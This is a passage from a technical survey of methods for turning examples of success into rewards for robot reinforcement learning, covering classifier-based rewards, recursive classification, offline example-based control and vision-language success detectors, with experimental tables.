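| Task | Questions | Training time | VICE with questions | Questions alone | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
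| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Singh and colleagues repeated every simulated experiment five times, and the results of VICE alone and of questions alone varied widely from run to run. The differences between these two methods may therefore be partly due to chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the fixed classifier's failure on all three tasks.

The bookshelf had several empty slots, and the examples showed books in different slots. The robot usually chose the slot nearest to where its arm started. With a single goal image, it would have gone to the same slot every time.

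### Keeping the classifier uncertain

A classifier can also give the states a robot visits too low a probability of success. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) gives the example of a maze with a zigzag path from one corner to the opposite one. Until the agent reaches the goal, every state it has visited is a negative example, and the user's examples of success are all far away. A network can easily separate the two groups and give every visited state a probability of 0, so the reward doesn't guide the agent toward the goal.

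Blended images and similar techniques make the scores smoother, but the result can be misleading. In the maze, the agent goes to a place just across the last wall from the goal and stays there, because a smoothed classifier gives high scores to places that are close to the goal in a straight line.

MURAL, the method of Li and colleagues, gives higher scores to states about which the data say little. It uses a technique called *conditional normalised maximum likelihood*. For every state whose reward it needs, the algorithm trains the classifier twice, once with that state added to the data as a success and once with it added as a failure. Let p₁ be the first classifier's probability that the state is a success, and p₀ the second classifier's probability that it is a failure. The reward is

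r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If the state is unlike anything in the data, both classifiers can easily fit the label they were given, so the reward is close to 0.5. If the state resembles many failures, the first classifier will have difficulty fitting the success label, so the reward is low.

The effect is easiest to calculate when the classifier has a separate parameter for every state. Suppose a state occurs G times among the success examples and N times among the policy's recordings. Adding it once more as a success gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding it as a failure gives p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The reward is therefore

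r(s) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

A state that is not among the examples scores 0.5 before the first visit, 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98. An ordinary classifier would give it 0 after a single visit. The gradual decline rewards the agent for exploring, but less each time it returns to the same unsuccessful state.

Real successes also lose value with repeated visits. A state that appears ten times among the examples starts at 0.92 and falls to 0.5 after ten visits. MURAL draws equal numbers of examples and policy states to train the classifier, which limits this decline but does not remove it.

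A neural network gives similar scores to similar states, so unvisited states that resemble the success examples score higher than other unvisited states. This helps direct exploration toward the goal. In one maze, the MURAL agent had covered only about 70% of the space by the end of training, because it ignored areas that did not seem to lead to the goal.

Training two classifiers took 15 to 21 seconds per state, and over four hours for 1,000 steps in the maze. Li and colleagues used *meta-learning*, which trains a network in advance so that it can adapt to a new example in one small update. This approximates both classifiers in about 0.009 seconds. The same 1,000 steps then took 39 seconds, compared with 24 for an ordinary classifier.

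Li and colleagues tested MURAL on two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a four-legged robot and a robot hand. MURAL generally learned faster than VICE and often reached a higher success rate. It also did better than VICE combined with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so the gain did not come from exploration alone. All the tests were in simulation, and the classifiers received coordinates such as the positions of the arm and the object. For the robot hand, the classifier received only the object's position, so the experimenters had already selected the feature that mattered.

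### Success classifiers on real robots today

Current systems for training real robots often go back to the simple recipe. HIL-SERL, a widely used one, trains a classifier before the policy starts to learn and uses its yes-or-no answer as the reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

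1. A person steers the robot through the task about ten times, which provides roughly 200 success images and 1,000 failure images in about five minutes.
2. A classifier learns from these images and usually reaches over 95% accuracy on a test set. If it makes false positives or false negatives, the person collects more examples to correct them.
3. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
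4. The policy trains on the robot with the classifier as its reward. The person watches and takes over the controls when the robot gets stuck or goes wrong.

A classifier with 95% accuracy can still accept many failed attempts, because it judges every frame. Suppose a failed attempt has 100 frames and the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of them. If the errors were independent, about 63% of failed attempts would contain at least one false success. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer failed attempts contain one, but the policy can learn to return to the states where they occur, which is why the extra examples in step 2 matter.

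HIL-SERL's policies nevertheless succeeded in 100% of trials at inserting a memory card, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took 6. Policies trained to copy human demonstrations and corrections succeeded in 29% of trials with the memory card and 2% with the belt. HIL-SERL also uses demonstrations and corrections, which probably help the classifier as well as the policy because they keep the robot near states like those in the classifier's training data. The robots in Singh and colleagues' experiments had no such guidance.

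*ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of reward to improve a vision-language-action model, a pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. It trains a separate classifier for each of eight tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster and inserting a wheel into a chair base. After 15 to 90 minutes of practice per task, the average success rate rose from 39.4% to 96.3%. HIL-SERL, which starts from an untrained policy, reached 31.9% in the same time. Both methods learn from a success classifier, so the gap reflects the value of pretraining more than that of the reward.

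Chen and colleagues list the classifier as the first limitation of ConRFT. They warn that the arm might move to a position the classifier mistakes for success, and that the policy might then learn to keep returning there. Singh described this problem in 2019, and ConRFT has no automatic defence against it. The person supervising training can intervene, and the policy also keeps copying its demonstrations to some extent, which discourages strange movements.

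HIL-SERL was still a standard point of comparison in September 2026, when *ReF-HIL* (2026) tested it on five real-robot tasks. Wan and colleagues' survey lists HIL-SERL under human judgment because a person takes over the controls, although its reward comes from a trained network. They argue that how much is lost by replacing a person's verdict with a model's depends on how far the new situations are from the model's training data. A classifier trained on ten attempts at one task in one laboratory may become unreliable even on a different table.

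## Learning a value function directly from success examples

The methods in the previous section train a classifier to recognise success, then train a value function on the classifier's output. Eysenbach and colleagues' method, *recursive classification of examples* (RCE), skips the first stage and trains one network to predict whether the robot will solve the task later.

They call the problem *example-based control*. The agent learns from a set of success examples, which don't include actions, and a set of transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The transitions show how the world responds to actions, but nothing about the task. As in the first section, the aim is to make success as likely as possible when the episode may stop at any step, but here the agent never receives the reward p(e=1|s). P(future success | s,a) denotes the probability of success after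 taking action a in state s.

### Recursive classification step by step

The network's output C(s,a) lies between 0 and 1. Ideally, it would learn to tell state-action pairs that lead to success from pairs drawn at random from the recordings. If the first group has a total weight equal to the overall probability of future success, and the second a weight of 1, the best possible classifier satisfies

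C(s,a) / (1 − C(s,a)) = P(future success | s,a).

The odds are therefore the value of the action. An output of 0.5 means certain success, while 0.27 means a value of 0.37, the value of a lasting success 100 steps away at γ = 0.99.

The difficulty is that nobody has collected the first group. The user supplied finished results and not the moves that led to them. RCE gets around this by splitting future success into two cases. With probability 1 − γ the episode stops now, and success depends on the present state. Otherwise it continues, and success depends on the next state. The user's examples cover the first case, and the network's own prediction covers the second. Training repeats these steps:

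1. The robot runs its current policy and adds the transitions to its recordings.
2. The algorithm draws some success examples and uses the current policy to fill in the missing actions. It pushes C towards 1 on these pairs, with weight 1 − γ.
3. It draws some transitions. For each one, the policy picks an action a′ in the next state, and the algorithm computes the odds there, w = C(s′,a′) / (1 − C(s′,a′)).
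4. It pushes C(s,a) towards 1 with weight γw, and towards 0 with weight 1.
5. It changes the policy to favour actions with a higher C.

Steps 2 and 4 together maximise

(1 − γ) E*[log C(s*,a)] + E[γw log C(s,a)] + E[log(1 − C(s,a))],

where E* averages over the success examples s* and E over the transitions. Suppose w is 0.5 and γ is 0.99. The transition then has a weight of 0.495 towards 1 and a weight of 1 towards 0, so the best output is 0.495/1.495, or about 0.33. Its odds are 0.495, slightly less than those of the next state. In this way, value spreads backwards from the examples.

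### Why examples can replace the reward

If a state appears among the success examples, step 2 gives it extra weight towards 1. Let p(s|e=1) be its share of the examples and p(s) its share of the transitions. For each time the state appears in the transitions, the extra weight is

(1 − γ) p(s|e=1) / p(s).

By Bayes' rule, this equals (1 − γ) p(e=1|s) / p(e=1), as long as the user visited states as often as they appear in the transitions. The constant p(e=1) scales every value equally and doesn't affect which action is best. Without it, the odds satisfy

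C(s,a) / (1 − C(s,a)) = (1 − γ) p(e=1|s) + γ E[C(s′,a′) / (1 − C(s′,a′))].

This is a *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of an action to the immediate reward and the value of what comes next. The first term on the right takes the reward's usual place. RCE never computes that term, because it comes from how often the state appears among the examples.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that training converges if the classifier has a separate entry for every state and action. They also prove that choosing the action with the highest C never makes the policy worse if the classifier is perfect. In practice, the network's probabilities were poorly calibrated even when the policy worked well.

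### Manipulation and image experiments

The main experiments covered seven simulated tasks, with 200 success examples for each. A robot arm had to open a drawer, push an object, lift one, close a box and move an object between bins. A robot hand had to open a door and hammer in a nail. The baselines were VICE, several similar methods that learn a reward from the examples, and SQIL, which does not learn a reward.

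RCE did best on all seven tasks. None of the baselines made any progress on hammering or on moving an object between bins, and SQIL made progress only on the two easiest tasks. For the arm tasks, the score was the distance or height that the object moved, so it doesn't measure how often the robot completed the task. RCE trains two classifiers and normally uses the lower prediction, but for the bin task Eysenbach and colleagues used the higher one, which improved the result substantially.

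On some tasks, RCE performed about as well with far fewer examples, using 20 for pushing and only one for the drawer. But it failed when the examples were states from whole demonstrations, probably because it treated the intermediate states as successes.

Three further tasks used camera images:

- The arm had to reach a puck that started each episode in a different place.
- It had to reach an object whose size changed from one episode to the next.
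- It had to clear an object off the table. The experimenters made the success examples by deleting the object from the simulated scene and putting the gripper in a random position.

RCE learned both reaching tasks faster than the baselines, and only RCE made progress on the clearing task. In the second task, the robot could not reproduce any example exactly because it could not change the object's size, so it must have learned something more general than a fixed goal. All the methods failed on image versions of the seven harder tasks.

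### SQIL and the 2024 rerun

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) is a forerunner of RCE that learns from demonstrations. It gives every step of a demonstration a reward of 1 and every step the agent takes itself a reward of 0, then runs an ordinary value-learning algorithm on batches drawn half from each source. Actions that lead back to demonstrated states gain value, so the agent learns to return when it strays. On four image-based games and three other simulated tasks, SQIL did better than plain copying and about as well as a method that learns a reward function.

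As the agent improves, its own good actions are added to the data with a reward of 0, which is the same conflict that affects VICE. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations keeps the effective reward for copying the expert at one half or more. Eysenbach and colleagues found that SQIL, like RCE, worked better with success examples than with states from whole demonstrations.

The large gap between RCE and SQIL in the 2021 experiments turned out to have another cause, RCE's use of *n-step returns*, which base part of each update on the prediction ten steps ahead so that information about success spreads faster. The version of SQIL in the comparison didn't use them, and it also replaced SQIL's original squared error with a classification loss. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, reran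 the experiments with the original code and found that SQIL with n-step returns performed almost identically to RCE. Their own version, which also used the squared error, did better than RCE on average.

The special weights and targets in RCE's loss therefore seem to matter little. The case for learning values without a separate reward model is stronger, because SQIL also did better than a learned reward in Ablett and colleagues' tests. They noticed that policies with high scores on the original door and hammer tasks exploited the simulator. One hit the door handle without grasping it, and another threw the hammer.

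### The user's unknown visiting frequency

The argument for replacing the reward with examples assumed that the user visits states as often as they appear in the robot's data. The success examples cannot show whether this is true. In Bayes' rule,

p(e=1|s) = p(s|e=1) p(e=1) / p(s),

the examples provide p(s|e=1), but p(s) is how often the user visited the state, including the times when the task was not solved.

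The shelf example from the first section shows what can go wrong. Suppose a user puts 90% of objects on the eye-level shelf and 10% on the floor shelf, and always succeeds. The robot's own data are 20% eye-level states and 80% floor states.

| | Eye-level shelf | Floor shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Share of success examples | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the user's visits | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the robot's data | 20% | 80% |
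| Ratio using the user's visits | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio using the robot's data | 4.5 | 0.125 |

Both shelves count equally as success, but the robot assigns the eye-level shelf 36 times the value. It would choose that shelf even if it could reach it only one time in ten, since 0.1 × 4.5 is 0.45, which is more than 0.125.

The robot's ratios would be correct for a different user, who tried the floor shelf four times as often as the other shelf and succeeded there only about 3% of the time. Both users would produce the same success examples. Any method that learns from such examples must assume something about p(s). According to Eysenbach and colleagues, earlier methods such as VICE made the same assumption without stating it. They found that RCE could still succeed when the assumption was false.

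### Preparing for the worst case

Another option is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable assumption about the user. Eysenbach and colleagues call this *robust example-based control*. Let d(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s, counting later steps less, and let q(s) be the state's share of the success examples. Leaving out the constant p(e=1), the policy's score is

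Σ d(s) q(s) / p(s).

An imaginary opponent picks p(s) to make this as low as possible. The worst choice is proportional to √(d(s)q(s)), which lowers the rating of successful states that the policy visits often. Substituting it gives a score of

(Σ √(d(s)q(s)))² = (1 − H²/2)², where H² = Σ (√d(s) − √q(s))².

H² is the *squared Hellinger distance*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they do not overlap at all. The best policy under the worst case is therefore the one whose visits match the success examples most closely. For the shelves, assuming that the robot spends all its time at one or the other, the scores are:

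| Share of time at the eye-level shelf | Worst-case score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.10 |

Under this measure, the best robot copies the user's 90–10 split. Because it uses both shelves, its policy would still partly work if the user later withdrew the eye-level examples as mistakes. But the user's habits determine the split, even though either shelf satisfies the user equally. *Goal distributions* raise a similar matching problem, and *f-Policy Gradients* (2023) trains goal-reaching agents by minimising measures from a family that includes this one.

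RCE may already behave somewhat like the robust version if it keeps collecting data. As the robot uses the eye-level shelf more, that shelf's share of the transitions rises and its ratio falls. At 90–10, both ratios are 1. The same effect made real successes lose their score under VICE, but here it stops the robot from concentrating on one kind of success. In a simple navigation task with two groups of success examples, an agent trained on fixed, evenly spread data went straight to the nearer group, but it visited both when it periodically collected new data.

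The theoretical support for this approach is limited. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that repeated training can settle on a policy that matches the examples exactly, but not that it will. Such a policy would also have to spend every step in a successful state, which is impossible in most tasks.

### Learning from fixed recordings

An agent that learns only from fixed recordings cannot correct its ratios by collecting more data. Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, developed an offline method called LAEO that still relies on the original assumption about visiting frequency. It uses the contrastive network f from the section on goal states, where e to the power of f(s,a,g) shows how much more often g follows the action than it occurs overall. The value of an action is proportional to the average over the success examples,

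Q(s,a) ∝ E*[exp f(s,a,s*)].

If a push makes one successful state five times as likely as usual and another three times as likely, its score is the average, 4. The network learns from the recordings alone, and the success examples are used only to compute this average. LAEO can therefore work with few examples. In a simulated pushing task with camera images, it did as well with one example as with 200, while ORIL, a method that trains a success classifier first, did worse with fewer examples. LAEO also kept improving as recordings were added, up to the largest set of about 300,000 attempts, but ORIL stopped improving.

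In another test, the gripper hid the block from the camera whenever it reached down to push. LAEO succeeded in 51.9% of attempts and ORIL in 33.9%. Hatch and colleagues had expected LAEO to do better because it does not train its predictions on later predictions. Training that way is error-prone when the current image is missing important information.

The main drawback is that the values are those of the policy that made the recordings. LAEO improves on that policy only once, so it may miss a better plan. In nearly all the experiments, Hatch and colleagues also averaged f itself instead of its exponential, which can change which action scores highest. Suppose one action makes the first of two successful states five times as likely as usual and the second only 0.05 times as likely, while another action leaves both at their usual rates. The formula above scores the first action higher, by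 2.5 to 1. Averaging f penalises an action that makes any one example unlikely, so it ranks the second action higher, which is wrong if the user would accept either state.

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, had already found a way to remove the unknown p(s) from the objective. They derive a lower bound on the logarithm of the success probability:

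log P(success) ≥ −KL(d‖q) + KL(d‖p) + constant.

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, another measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, so dropping the term that contains p leaves a valid but weaker bound. The policy then has to match the success examples, as if imitating an expert who could teleport to a solved state. Like the worst-case version, this copies the proportions in the user's examples.

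The SMODICE algorithm did best on all four example-based tasks in its paper's tests and was the only algorithm that learned to open a microwave. An offline version of RCE solved the other three tasks, but less well, and its performance fluctuated during training.

Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, do without a value function as well. Their method, TAILO, trains a classifier to score each state by its resemblance to the success examples. It then copies the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

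W = Σⱼ γʲ exp(αR(sᵢ₊ⱼ)), for j = 0, 1, 2, …,

where i is the step at which the action occurred, R is the classifier's log-odds and α controls how strongly good states stand out. An action gets a large weight if the recording later reaches successful-looking states. TAILO was slightly better than the alternatives, including SMODICE and RCE, on three of four example-based tasks and about equal on the fourth. It needs recordings that already contain good stretches of behaviour, since it has no other way to work out a route.

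### Exploration and inflated values

When the robot can collect its own data, the harder problem is often reaching a successful state at all. A picture of a loaded dishwasher doesn't show the long sequence of actions needed to load one. Ablett and colleagues therefore also ask the user for examples of simple auxiliary tasks, such as reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. Each task has its own policy and value function. During training, a scheduler switches between the policies within an episode, and all of them learn from the resulting data.

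The more varied data created a new problem. Some states received higher values than the success examples themselves, and the robot went to those states instead of finishing. In one case it grasped two blocks at once, and in another it almost inserted the wrong block. These errors resemble the false positives of a success classifier, although the method has no separate classifier to fool. The remedy is to penalise any value above the average for the success examples:

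penalty = λ E[max(0, Q(s,a) − E*[V(s*)])²],

where V is the value of a state and λ sets the strength. A second term similarly penalises values below the lowest possible return. RCE doesn't need this penalty, because its classification loss never gives an ordinary transition a higher target than a success example.

The full method, VPACE, learned more efficiently than RCE and SQIL across 19 simulated tasks. On a real arm, it learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL learned neither task. The user collected the 50 examples for each task and auxiliary task in less than a minute. Both real-arm tasks were simple, however. The arm moved only along a line or in a plane, and VPACE received measured positions instead of images.

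### From success examples to labelled attempts

Later work separates the prediction of future states from the task even further. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses *successor measures*, which, like LAEO's network, describe the states likely to follow an action. Unlike LAEO, it models many policies at once, so it can search for a better policy when a new task arrives. The new task is given as a reward function, so success examples must again be turned into a reward.

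Other recent methods predict future success from judgments of whether the robot's own attempts succeeded. Tsao and colleagues distinguish predicting whether a state is successful from predicting whether an action in that state is likely to lead to success. RCE also predicts the latter. Wu and colleagues train their success predictor partly on its own later predictions, much as RCE does, and keep updating it as the policy changes. This raised overall success rates on real robots by 20% to 26% over the initial policies.

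Verdicts on the robot's attempts avoid the shelf problem because they cover failures as well as successes, and the number of attempts at each shelf is known. If the robot made 20 attempts at the eye-level shelf and 80 at the floor shelf, and all of them succeeded, both shelves would have a success rate of 100%, regardless of the user's habits. However, someone or something would have to judge all 100 attempts.

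## General success detectors built on pretrained models

A success classifier could supply those verdicts, but each new task needs its own labelled images and its own classifier. A general success detector instead takes a video of the attempt and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", so the user can change the task by changing the instruction.

Most of these detectors start from a *vision-language model* (VLM), a network trained on a huge collection of pictures, videos and text. Because that collection includes many everyday objects, such as cups and shelves, a VLM may work with a camera angle or on a task where a classifier trained on data from one laboratory would fail.

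### Turning a judgment into a reward

A success detector outputs a yes or no, a score for the whole attempt, or an estimate of progress after every frame. A yes-or-no answer or a score usually becomes a single reward at the end of the episode. Progress estimates can give a reward at every step, so a robot that lifts a cup and then drops it still learns that lifting helped.

The detector can also decide when an episode ends. *CriticHack* describes the published training recipe for Robometer, one of the 2026 models covered below. The reward at each step is the predicted progress minus a fixed penalty, which presumably discourages the robot from hovering. The episode ends once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6, so a person only has to put the objects back between attempts. But a false positive both rewards a failure and ends the attempt before the robot can correct it.

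### Success as a question about a video

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) phrased each task as a question, such as "Did the robot successfully insert the large gear?" People watched recorded attempts and marked the frame where success first occurred. The researchers cut each recording into clips of eight frames, spaced one second apart, and labelled a clip "yes" if it ended with the task solved. They then trained Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, to answer the question correctly for each clip.

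For the gear tasks, an attempt counted as a success only if the answer was no for the first clip and yes for the last. This rules out attempts in which the gear was already in place.

The table compares Flamingo with detectors that other teams built specifically for each setting. Balanced accuracy gives successes and failures equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test | Special detector (%) | Flamingo (%) |
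|---|---|---|
| Simulated household, familiar tasks | 80.6 | 83.4 |
| Simulated household, new tasks | 49.9 | 59.3 |
| Real arm inserting a large gear, usual camera | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Same task, camera on the other side | 50.9 | 89.7 |
| Same task, extra objects in view | 71.8 | 90.6 |

Pretraining helped with changes in what the camera saw, but the large gear is the most favorable case. For removing the small gear, the specialized detector still scored higher from the new camera angle, with 85.8% against the pretrained detector's 76.7%. New tasks were much harder. The pretrained detector scored 59.3% on them, far below the roughly 88% that people reach when they judge the same household recordings.

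Flamingo also needed a lot of labelled data from each setting, including over 100,000 demonstrations for the gears. Without training on this data, it did no better than chance in the household setting. On first-person videos of everyday activities, it reached 99% on the training clips but only 62% on new videos.

### Similarity between a frame and a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used no robot data at all. They took CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, and made the match itself the reward:

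R(s) = **s** · **g**.

Here **s** is CLIP's vector for the current frame and **g** is its vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", both scaled to length 1. LIV, described earlier, also compared frames with sentences, but only after training on cooking videos.

A picture of a standing robot also matches this sentence fairly well, because it shows a humanoid robot. An optional correction therefore adds a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", with its own list **b**. It draws a line through **b** and **g** and moves **s** part of the way towards its nearest point on that line, **s**ₗ:

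R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α**s**ₗ + (1 − α)**s** − **g**‖².

This is the plain similarity when α = 0, but when α = 1 it depends only on the position along the line, which removes the effect of anything in the picture unrelated to the difference between the two sentences.

With the plain similarity as its reward, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. A test attempt counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. All 100 attempts succeeded for each of these five poses, compared with 64% for "hands on hips" and none for crossing its arms or standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

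The method depended heavily on how the scene looked. The robot knelt successfully 36% of the time with the simulator's original colours. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Model size also mattered. Only the largest of four CLIP models taught the robot to kneel, and the other three scored 0%. The match between reward and human labels improved smoothly with size, so a developer could not easily have used it to predict when training would start to work.

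### Progress from shuffled frames

CLIP processes one frame at a time, so it is better suited to judging a pose than a task with several steps. Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives a VLM many frames from one recording in shuffled order and prompts it to estimate a completion percentage for each. If the frames were in order, the model could give plausible answers by counting upwards without using the images.

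The usual test is *value-order correlation*, the correlation between the order of the frames in a successful recording and the progress the model assigns to them. It is 1 if the predictions always rise with time and −1 if they always fall.

GVL works much better with some VLMs than with others. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that the weaker ones understand the video well enough but are bad at writing down numbers. They therefore avoid numbers. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task, then asks whether this is true. The reward is

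rₜ = log p("True" | frames up to t, instruction),

the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True". The model never has to produce the word, because the program reads the probability directly.

For example, if this probability is 0.02, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 at four points in an attempt, the rewards are about −3.9, −2.3, −0.9 and −0.2. To draw a progress curve, TOPReward rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0, 0.44, 0.81 and 1. The rescaling requires the whole recording, so a robot cannot use the rescaled values while acting. It also gives a 1 to the best moment of every attempt, even a failed one, so comparing attempts requires the original values.

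The table shows the value-order correlation on 33 sets of real-robot recordings.

| Vision-language model | GVL | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Gemini is the exception, possibly because its interface puts every prompt into a chat format, which also hurt TOPReward on the other models.

A reward that increased with time regardless of the video would score a perfect 1 on this test. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired 150 successful recordings with instructions for other tasks. The mismatch lowered the average reward from −1.68 to −5.04, a 29-fold drop in the typical probability of "True", so the reward does depend on the instruction.

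TOPReward tests its reward on real robots by training a policy to copy 50 demonstrations per task, with more weight on the steps where the reward rose. This beat plain copying on all six tasks. The score rose from 7 to 10 out of 10 for picking up a cube, but only from 2 to 3 for putting a toy car in a box. The paper does not use the reward for trial-and-error learning.

### RoboReward and its manufactured failures

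A VLM can also learn from robot recordings with known scores. The difficulty is that people mostly record robots succeeding, because they want other robots to copy the result. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, solved this by turning successes into failures in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure at cleaning the pot.
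- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot appears to stop before finishing.

Lee and colleagues describe the first method as hindsight relabelling in reverse. Language models wrote the new instructions, and a VLM removed examples whose scores did not fit. They also added recordings from RoboArena, where robots fail naturally and people score the attempts. This gave about 45,000 training examples.

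RoboReward scores a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies learned much faster from a model trained to predict five levels of progress than from one trained to predict success or failure, and a continuous scale did not improve on the five levels.

The RoboReward benchmark has 2,831 examples that people checked. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, GPT-5 by 0.81, and the Qwen3-VL model that RoboReward was built on by 0.89. These general models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Errors also varied widely between sets of recordings. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set and 1.37 on another.

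Without the manufactured failures, the smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, although its error on the RoboArena recordings hardly changed. Natural failures from one type of robot evidently did not teach it to recognise failures elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues then used different judges to train a real robot arm on two tasks. Training started from a pretrained policy, and they measured each success rate over 20 trials.

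| Source of the reward | Benchmark error | Move a toy monkey (%) | Open a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50 | 80 |
| A person | – | 75 | 90 |

### Robometer and comparisons between attempts

It is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment, but easy to say that a success is better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use this to learn from failures that nobody has scored. Their model, also built on Qwen3-VL, has 4 billion parameters and three training objectives:

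1. **Progress.** In a successful recording, the target rises evenly from start to finish, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. This is only a rough guide, since real progress is rarely so even.
2. **Success.** The target is 1 for the last frame of a successful recording and 0 for the others.
3. **Preference.** The model sees two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. If it gives the better video a probability p, the loss is −log p.

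Some pairs consist of a success and a failure at the same task. Others show two different tasks, only one of which fits the instruction. The rest contain a successful video and a version of it that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. All videos have eight frames, so the model cannot choose between them by length.

The training set, RBM-1M, has more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robots. About 140,000 come from collections that include failures or partial successes, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. In one simulated set, the failures came from replaying successful movements with random errors added.

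The next table shows what the comparisons contributed on recordings from laboratories outside the training data. *Ranking* is a correlation between the model's final scores and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Without ties, a value of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

| Training | Value-order correlation | Ranking | Average gap between success and failure |
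|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and success only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The value-order correlation barely changed while the ranking score doubled. A model can therefore track progress through successful attempts almost perfectly and still be poor at distinguishing them from failures, as a reward must. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on ranking.

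Liang and colleagues also trained a real arm with Robometer as the judge. On a single-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. It reached 55% with the smaller RoboReward model, partly because that model often gave the full score for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, the rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. But Robometer's only input is images, so it can miss a weak grip until the object falls.

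### Models compared with people and rules

In their survey, Wan and colleagues compare the four kinds of judge on two properties. *Availability* covers how few resources a judgment takes, how early it arrives and how often a robot can get one. *Credibility* is how much we can infer about the task from a high score.

| Judge | Availability | Why a high score may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Slow and expensive | People can be subjective or inconsistent |
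| A written rule | Cheap once the positions of objects are known | The rule may leave out part of the task |
| A trained or pretrained model | Cheap, and possible at every frame | The situation may be unlike the training data |
| Signals inside the policy, such as its confidence | Almost free | The policy may not recognise its own failure |

The survey's title refers to a pattern across the literature in which credibility falls as availability rises. Wan and colleagues do not measure both properties on a common scale.

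The closest thing to an exception is the *goal predicate*, a true-or-false rule that a simulator applies to the state of the world. For the cup, it might require the base to be within a centimetre of the shelf's surface and the gripper to be open. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, defines success this way. Checking such a rule takes little enough computation that it can also be used to filter training data. MimicGen adapts a few human demonstrations to thousands of new object positions, runs them in simulation and keeps those that pass.

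Unlike a learned detector, a predicate gives the same answer whatever the lighting, the camera angle or the appearance of the arm. But it needs exact object positions, which largely confines it to simulation, and someone has to write a new rule for every task, whereas a general detector needs only a new sentence. The rule can also be wrong. For example, it might pass a cup balanced on the edge of the shelf, and such an error affects every result that depends on the rule. Wan and colleagues note that benchmarks report their predicates' error rates far less often than the success rates of policies.

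### What accuracy on fixed recordings measures

The benchmark figures for these detectors measure how well a detector's answers agree, on average, with the labels in a fixed collection of recordings. The figures depend heavily on which collection is used, as the value-order correlations for TOPReward and Robometer show.

| Recordings | Who ran the test | TOPReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 public robot datasets | Chen and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.84 |
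| ManiRewardBench | Chen and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Robometer's test set from new laboratories | Liang and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.94 |

Each method outperforms the other when its own developers run the test. The two groups calculate the correlation slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fall to 0.40. Differences in prompt format may partly explain it, since TOPReward is so sensitive to them.

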